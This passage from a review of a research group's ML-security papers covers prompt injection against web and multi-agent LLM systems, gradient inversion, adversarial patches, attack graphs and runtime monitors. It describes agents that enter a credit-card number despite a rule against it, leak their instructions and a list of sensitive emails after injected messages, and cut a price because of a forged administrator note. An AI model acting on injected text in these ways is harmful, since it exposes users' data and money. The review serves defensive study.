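Wu and colleagues then changed one component at a time and tested each change on 100 sampled attacks from web pages. Skyvern 1.0's planner is instructed to keep to the user's goal. Of the attacks that reached the planning stage, 70.73% were stopped there with this instruction and 54.05% without it. Agent-E's planner had been working from another component's summary. Giving it the user's original request as well raised the share of attacks stopped at that stage from 19.35% to 43.59%. These results support Shapira and colleagues' diagnosis that agents lose track of the task,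 and their idea of checking actions against that task.

Instructions in a prompt are still a weak safeguard. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit-card number. It had derived a rule against giving out sensitive information and at first left the field blank. But it did not detect that the form had gone through, and it kept trying to submit it. After several rounds it treated the number as necessary and entered it, although the rule was still in its prompt.

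### Risks from the provider's side

Two of the group's early studies of language models, both from 2024, examined the danger from people who supply an application, rather than from outside text as in prompt injection. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT by giving the model instructions and files. In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), Antebi, Azulay and colleagues warned that a malicious builder could use such a chatbot to put users' privacy and security at risk. Users do not normally see the builder's instructions.

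Stressful text in a model's instructions can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the text contains no attack. For *FreakOut-LLM* (2026), Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues put stressful, relaxing or neutral passages into the instructions of ten models and then made harmful requests. The models complied with 2.61% of requests after a stressful passage and 1.58% after a neutral one. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only five of the ten models showed it clearly.

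Coding assistants can expose private code because they send pieces of the programmer's files to the provider with each request. One piece may reveal little, but over weeks the provider could receive much of a company's code. In *CodeCloak* (2024), Finkman Noah, Shapira and colleagues measured this leakage by trying to rebuild the original code from the prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, to build an agent that edits each prompt before it leaves the programmer's computer.

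CodeCloak is meant to reveal as little code as possible while keeping the assistant's suggestions useful. These aims conflict because removing code from a prompt protects privacy but gives the assistant less to work from, so the agent has to learn which parts the assistant doesn't need. The team tested it with the code models StarCoder and Code Llama.

### Rebuilding private documents from training updates

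Private data can also leak while a model is being trained. In *Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models*, Ben Hemo, Zolfi and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about scanned documents, which process both images and text. They looked at federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each organisation calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its own documents and sends only this result, called a gradient, to a central server.

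The attacker can read the gradients, either at the server or on the way there, and knows the model's current weights. He also has a blank copy of the form, which is plausible for invoices or medical paperwork. He fills the unknown areas with random pixels, calculates the gradient this document would produce, and adjusts the pixels to bring it closer to the real one:

minimise D(g(x), g*) + w × R(x)

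Here x is the attacker's document, g(x) is its gradient, and g* is the gradient from the real document. D measures the difference between the two gradients. R penalises features that are unlikely in a printed form, such as colour and noise, and its weight w shrinks as the reconstruction improves.

The researchers tested the attack on 395 invoices based on 90 templates. It recovered 70.1% of the words exactly from Donut, a model that reads the page image directly, and 82.1% from LayoutLMv3, which also receives the text and its position on the page. The best of four earlier methods recovered 5.8% from Donut and 1.1% from LayoutLMv3. Matching gradients alone recovered 42.6% of the words from Donut. Penalising colour raised this to 61%, and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels raised it to 70.2%. The remaining two penalties, including one the researchers designed for small text,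 made almost no difference to this figure.

These results require the attacker to know the exact question and answer used in training. If either is missing, the attacker recovers about 1% of the words. Ben Hemo and colleagues rely on earlier methods to extract both from the gradient first, and their main figures assume that this step worked perfectly. The attack also becomes much less effective as training continues, because the model focuses on the parts of the page that matter for the answer and its gradients contain less information about the rest.

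As a defence, the researchers propose that organisations add faint noise to the blank forms they publish. An attacker who starts from such a form gets misleading gradients. The model is still trained on clean documents and loses no accuracy. Noise designed for this purpose worked with changes of just over 8 brightness levels out of 255, whereas random noise needed more than 32. The protection would fail if the attacker found a clean copy of the form, and many exist for forms already in use.

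## Defending deployed models and assessing their risk

An organisation that runs a vulnerable model can try to catch attacks as they happen, or work out beforehand which ones would do the most harm. Shabtai and his co-authors have worked on both approaches, for single models and for larger systems that include a model.

### Catching doctored products at the checkout

A smart shopping cart uses cameras and an object detector to recognise what a customer puts in, so nobody has to scan it. A thief could stick an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that misleads a vision model, on a bottle of wine so that the cart charges for milk. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, presents a defence against this attack.

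X-Detect makes its own guess at the main product in view and raises an alarm if the object detector disagrees. It relies on the attacker having tuned the patch to one task and one way of processing the picture, so that changing either should weaken the patch. It has two parts:

- The object extraction detector cuts the product out of its background and compares it with ten stored pictures of each product. A method called SIFT finds distinctive points in each image and counts how many match. The seven closest pictures then vote on what the product is.
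- The scene processing detector keeps the cart's own model but changes the picture first, for instance by blurring, sharpening or darkening it. It runs the model on each version and picks the product with the highest total probability.

Both parts give staff something to look at before they accuse anyone, either the matching points or the altered pictures.

The researchers combined scene processing and object extraction in two ways. The voting version adds up their probabilities. The two-stage version runs scene processing first, then runs object extraction only if scene processing raises an alarm. This is faster and causes fewer false alarms than voting, but misses more attacks.

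In a digital test, the researchers pasted patches onto 100 photographs of fruit and pizza, and X-Detect was more accurate than two earlier defences, Ad-YOLO and SAC. In the physical test, they fitted a cart with two webcams, stuck 17 different patches on real products and recorded 1,700 videos, plus another 1,700 of products without patches. They calculated the detection rates using only patches that had fooled the cart's model.

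| Defence | Attacks detected, patch made for the cart's model | False alarms | Attacks detected, patch made for another type of model | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object extraction alone | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| Scene processing alone | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| Voting | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| Two-stage | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |
| Ad-YOLO | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| SAC | 40% | 32% | 45% | 42% |

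The paper's headline false-alarm rate is 0%, but the combined versions raised false alarms when the cart ran other types of object detector. Even 2% would be a nuisance in a shop. If one product in a thousand carried a patch, the two-stage version would raise more than 25 false alarms for every attack it caught. The tests covered only patches that make a model misname a product, not attacks that hide an object altogether, such as the lens sticker in *The Translucent Patch*.

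### When the attacker knows about the defence

Many defences fail once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

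One of the defences repeats the user's request after any outside text, to keep the model on task. A standard set of attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks tailored to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious step as something the model had to do before it could finish the user's task, much like the disguised comments in *Mind the Web*. These figures don't directly measure how well patch detectors work, but Nasr and colleagues point out that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken defences for image models too.

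Hofman and colleagues tested X-Detect against attackers who knew how it worked. They modified an existing patch attack in three ways. The first version also rewarded patches for increasing the number of matching points between the product and the one it was meant to pass for. The second optimised the patch while applying the same blurring and other changes that X-Detect uses, and the third did both. None of these attacks produced a working patch against X-Detect's real settings, so they relaxed the settings. The two combined versions of X-Detect then caught 90% to 96% of the patches that fooled the cart's model.

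These results are less reassuring than they look. The same two versions had caught 92% and 88% against attackers who knew the cart's model but not the defence. Attackers who also knew the defence did no better, and usually did worse. The object extraction detector caught every patch from the attack aimed at it. But an attacker can always ignore what he knows about a defence and do as well as before, so an adaptive attack that does worse is a weak one.

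One likely cause is that the object extraction detector counts matching points, and this count changes in jumps. That gives little guidance to an attack that improves a patch through many tiny adjustments. An attacker who searched by trial and error would not have this difficulty. The researchers conclude that evading X-Detect is "not possible", but they showed only that three variants of one attack failed.

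### Scoring the risks of a production system

Protecting the model itself does not help if an attacker can change its training data. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) set out to cover every route an attacker might take to reach a model in commercial use. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the work in 2023.

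A research model usually runs on one machine with a fixed dataset. A production system keeps collecting new data, checks and labels it, retrains the model, compares the new version with the old one and serves predictions to customers, mostly without human involvement. The researchers drew on Uber's and Google's platforms to list 15 components an attacker might target.

They then named eight threats. An attacker might evade the model, corrupt it, flood it with wrong predictions until it is useless, or slow it down. The other four threats are leaks, which could reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, general properties of that data, the records themselves, or the model. The researchers catalogued 21 attack techniques for these threats, along with the access and knowledge each one requires. The catalogue has no technique for the slowdown threat, and the group's own slowdown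 attacks came later.

To rank the techniques, they asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare attack characteristics in pairs. For example, the experts judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data resembling the training set or to control what a sensor records, and how much harder. They then used a standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, to turn the answers into weights, from which they calculated a severity score for each attack.

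Copying a model by querying it scored highest, at 8.0, followed by evasion using only the model's decisions, at 7.9. Poisoning attacks scored between 5.6 and 6.8 because they require write access to the training data. The eight experts agreed closely (0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but agreement among so few people is weak evidence that they are right, and the researchers did not compare the scores with real incidents. The experts also gave denial of service about a third of the weight of tampering, which might suit a film-recommendation service but not a self-driving car.

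### Following an attack through the network

A severity score describes an attack in general, but the threat to a particular company depends on what the attacker can reach. Security analysts often work this out with attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take to achieve a goal and the conditions for each step. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022), by David Tayouri, Shabtai and two colleagues, describes MulVAL, a widely used open-source tool for drawing these graphs. MulVAL needs a list of known vulnerabilities, a description of the network, the security policy and a set of rules.

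Each rule has the form "if all these conditions hold, the attacker gains this". For example, if a program on a server has a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network, he can run his own code on the server. That result can satisfy a condition of another rule, and so on until the attacker's goal is reached or no more rules apply.

MulVAL had no way to represent a machine-learning model or its training data. It treated a file of training examples like any other file, although someone who alters that file can change decisions made on a different machine. Bitton and colleagues added facts describing the components of a machine-learning system and rules for the attacks on them.

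They demonstrated the extension on a small imaginary company whose goal is to keep attackers from evading its model. One attack path goes as follows:

1. The attacker reaches the company's public web server from the internet.
2. He exploits a flaw in its software and takes control of it.
3. The internal firewall lets the web server connect to the database that holds the training data, so he can now reach that too.
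4. A second flaw, in the database, lets him change the data.
5. The company retrains its model every hour, so the model soon learns from his poisoned examples and misclassifies the inputs he has chosen.

The risk of a path is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. The two ordinary software flaws have likelihoods of 0.71 and 0.61, which come from standard ratings of how complicated they are to exploit. The poisoning attack gets 0.35 and the impact is 0.66:

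0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

In the other, much shorter path, the attacker signs up as a customer, queries the model and uses the answers to build an adversarial example. This path has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, which gives a risk of 0.20. The company should therefore deal with it first, even though poisoning would do more damage.

That ranking is fragile. The paper's printed formula assigns 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, while the worked example does the reverse. The formula is probably a misprint, but following it would raise the poisoning path to 0.20 and make the two paths equal. The likelihoods also come from labels converted into numbers, not from measurements of how often such attacks succeed. The paths are more useful than the figures because they could show a security team that its web server is a way into its model.

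In 2025 Edan Habler and several of the same authors published a related threat analysis of open radio access networks, which are mobile networks built from components from different suppliers.

### Attack graphs for groups of agents

Some LLM-based applications divide a job among several agents that pass their results to each other, so one agent's mistake or compromise can spread to the rest. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025, with Shabtai as last author) extends MulVAL to cover such applications.

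An analyst first describes which agents take requests from users, which tools each one has, how they communicate and which of them use the internet. ATAG then looks up each agent's language model in a database of known weaknesses that the researchers compiled. MulVAL combines these facts with new rules to draw the graph.

One of the two test applications planned trips with three agents. The first extracted the destination and dates from the user's request, the second researched the destination online, and the third wrote the itinerary. In the attack, someone added a line to the request telling the application to prefer a certain travel blog. The first agent did not filter this out, so the second visited the blog, where hidden text praised a bar in Palermo. The coordinates given for the bar were in the Austrian Alps, but the third agent added it to the itinerary.

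ATAG represents this attack as three linked rules. The first agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, has no filter and runs on a model with a recorded weakness of the right kind. The second is at risk if the first is compromised and passes data to it, it has internet access and its model has a suitable weakness. Similar conditions apply to the third. The graph shows where a defender could interrupt the attack, for example by adding a filter to the first agent.

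The other application used five agents to answer email. An attacker's first message threatened the agents with termination and asked for their instructions, which the application sent. The second message asked for a list of recent emails marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential". Using only the permissions it already had for its job, the agent that drafts replies searched the mailbox and sent the list.

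Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG "successfully captured" all the attacks they demonstrated. But they wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so the result shows that MulVAL can express such attacks, not that ATAG would find new ones. An analyst would have to describe each application by hand and add rules for any attack the existing ones do not cover.

ATAG is also limited by its database, which held 44 records covering 37 versions of language models, taken from three papers and the group's own experiments. A model missing from the database would look safe, and companies replace their models often. Weaknesses in language models are also less consistent than software flaws, which stay in a given version of a program until someone fixes them. A model may follow a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next. ATAG uses published success rates to allow for this, but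 those rates depend on the prompt, the tools and the wording of the attack.

To estimate how much harm a compromised agent could do, ATAG counts its connections to other agents. That could be badly misleading, since an agent with one connection and access to a bank account would score lower than a harmless one with five.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) criticise security frameworks more broadly. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, they compared 16 frameworks and found that they covered unpredictable behaviour worst. Their organisation is small and they drafted their list of threats with generative AI, so their scores deserve little weight. But they give a plausible explanation, which is that most frameworks assume a program follows a fixed sequence of steps, while groups of agents don't.

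### Monitoring agents while they run

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by learning normal behaviour instead of relying on a list of known attacks. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to multi-agent systems. It uses autoencoders, as the group's network detector Kitsune did in 2018.

LumiMAS records every language-model call and tool use. One autoencoder learns the normal pattern of measurements such as running time and the amount of text processed. A second learns the normal content of the agents' text, which another model has converted into numbers. A third combines the two. If an autoencoder reproduces a run badly, the run is unusual and LumiMAS raises an alarm. Two further agents then try to identify the kind of failure and the agent that started it.

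The researchers collected more than 2,000 normal runs for each application and tested the monitor on 200 other runs, half of which contained a failure. They compared it with GPT-4o, which they asked to judge each agent's input and output.

| Type of failure | LumiMAS: failures detected | LumiMAS: false alarms | GPT-4o: failures detected | GPT-4o: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts (hallucination) | 64.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
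| Biased answers | 65.4% | 32.6% | 92.6% | 11.2% |
| Prompt injection by the user | 84.2% | 23.8% | 90.3% | 49.2% |
| Prompt injection through a web page | 94.2% | 6.0% | 96.6% | 87.2% |
| Poisoned stored data | 60.8% | 65.4% | 89.0% | 29.6% |

LumiMAS's combined detector had an average accuracy of 75%, compared with about 71% for GPT-4o. Its greater advantage was in speed and cost, as it took 0.057 seconds per decision and used no paid model calls to detect a failure, while GPT-4o took more than eight seconds. Training took about five minutes on a graphics card or just over an hour on an ordinary processor, but an operator also has to produce normal runs for training and retrain the monitor after major changes, such as replacing a tool.

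On poisoned data, the combined detector did slightly worse than chance. The text-only detector reached 71.5% accuracy on the same data, so adding measurements such as running time lowered accuracy. The best result in the table was for an attack that is easy to notice. The injected web page lured the agent into following one link after another, which changes how long the run takes and how many tools the agent uses. An agent that quietly sent one password to an attacker would change those measurements much less.

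False alarms are the main practical difficulty. The false-alarm rate averaged 26.7%, so if one run in a hundred contained a failure, there would be about 34 false alarms for each real one. Solomon and colleagues report that the agent that classifies failures cut this rate by roughly 60% by dismissing some alarms. That would still leave about 14 false alarms for each real one, even if the agent never dismissed a real alarm. The agent also tended to mistake attacks for hallucinations, which could lead an operator to treat them as ordinary errors.

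LumiMAS learns only from normal runs, but the researchers set its alarm threshold using a separate set of runs that included failures. A company without such examples would have to guess the threshold. The main experiments also did not include an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to make the attack look normal, whereas X-Detect was tested against a version of this.

### Red-teaming and the rest of the system

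Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The views on it described here come from papers Shabtai co-wrote, so he shares them with his co-authors. The papers treat attacks on a model as one part of a security assessment. Bitton and colleagues criticise the standard toolkits for generating adversarial examples for measuring how easily a model fails while ignoring where and how a company uses it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest their database of weaknesses as a resource for red teams, and argue that tests set up by hand are poorly suited to continuous checks. They also propose using attack graphs to simulate an attacker who adapts as he learns.

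OpenAI has concentrated on making the model itself harder to fool. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained one model to find prompt injections while other models learned to resist them, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one set of test scenarios, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had, but fewer than 4% of its attempts worked on GPT-5.6. Unlike ATAG, this method can discover attacks that nobody has listed. It does not show how far an attacker could get after a successful attack, and the researchers call robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red also got an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an item to 50 cents by forging details in a message so that it appeared to come from an administrator. Better training might have made the agent more likely to reject the message, but verifying the sender's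 identity outside the model would have stopped the attack however convincing the message was.
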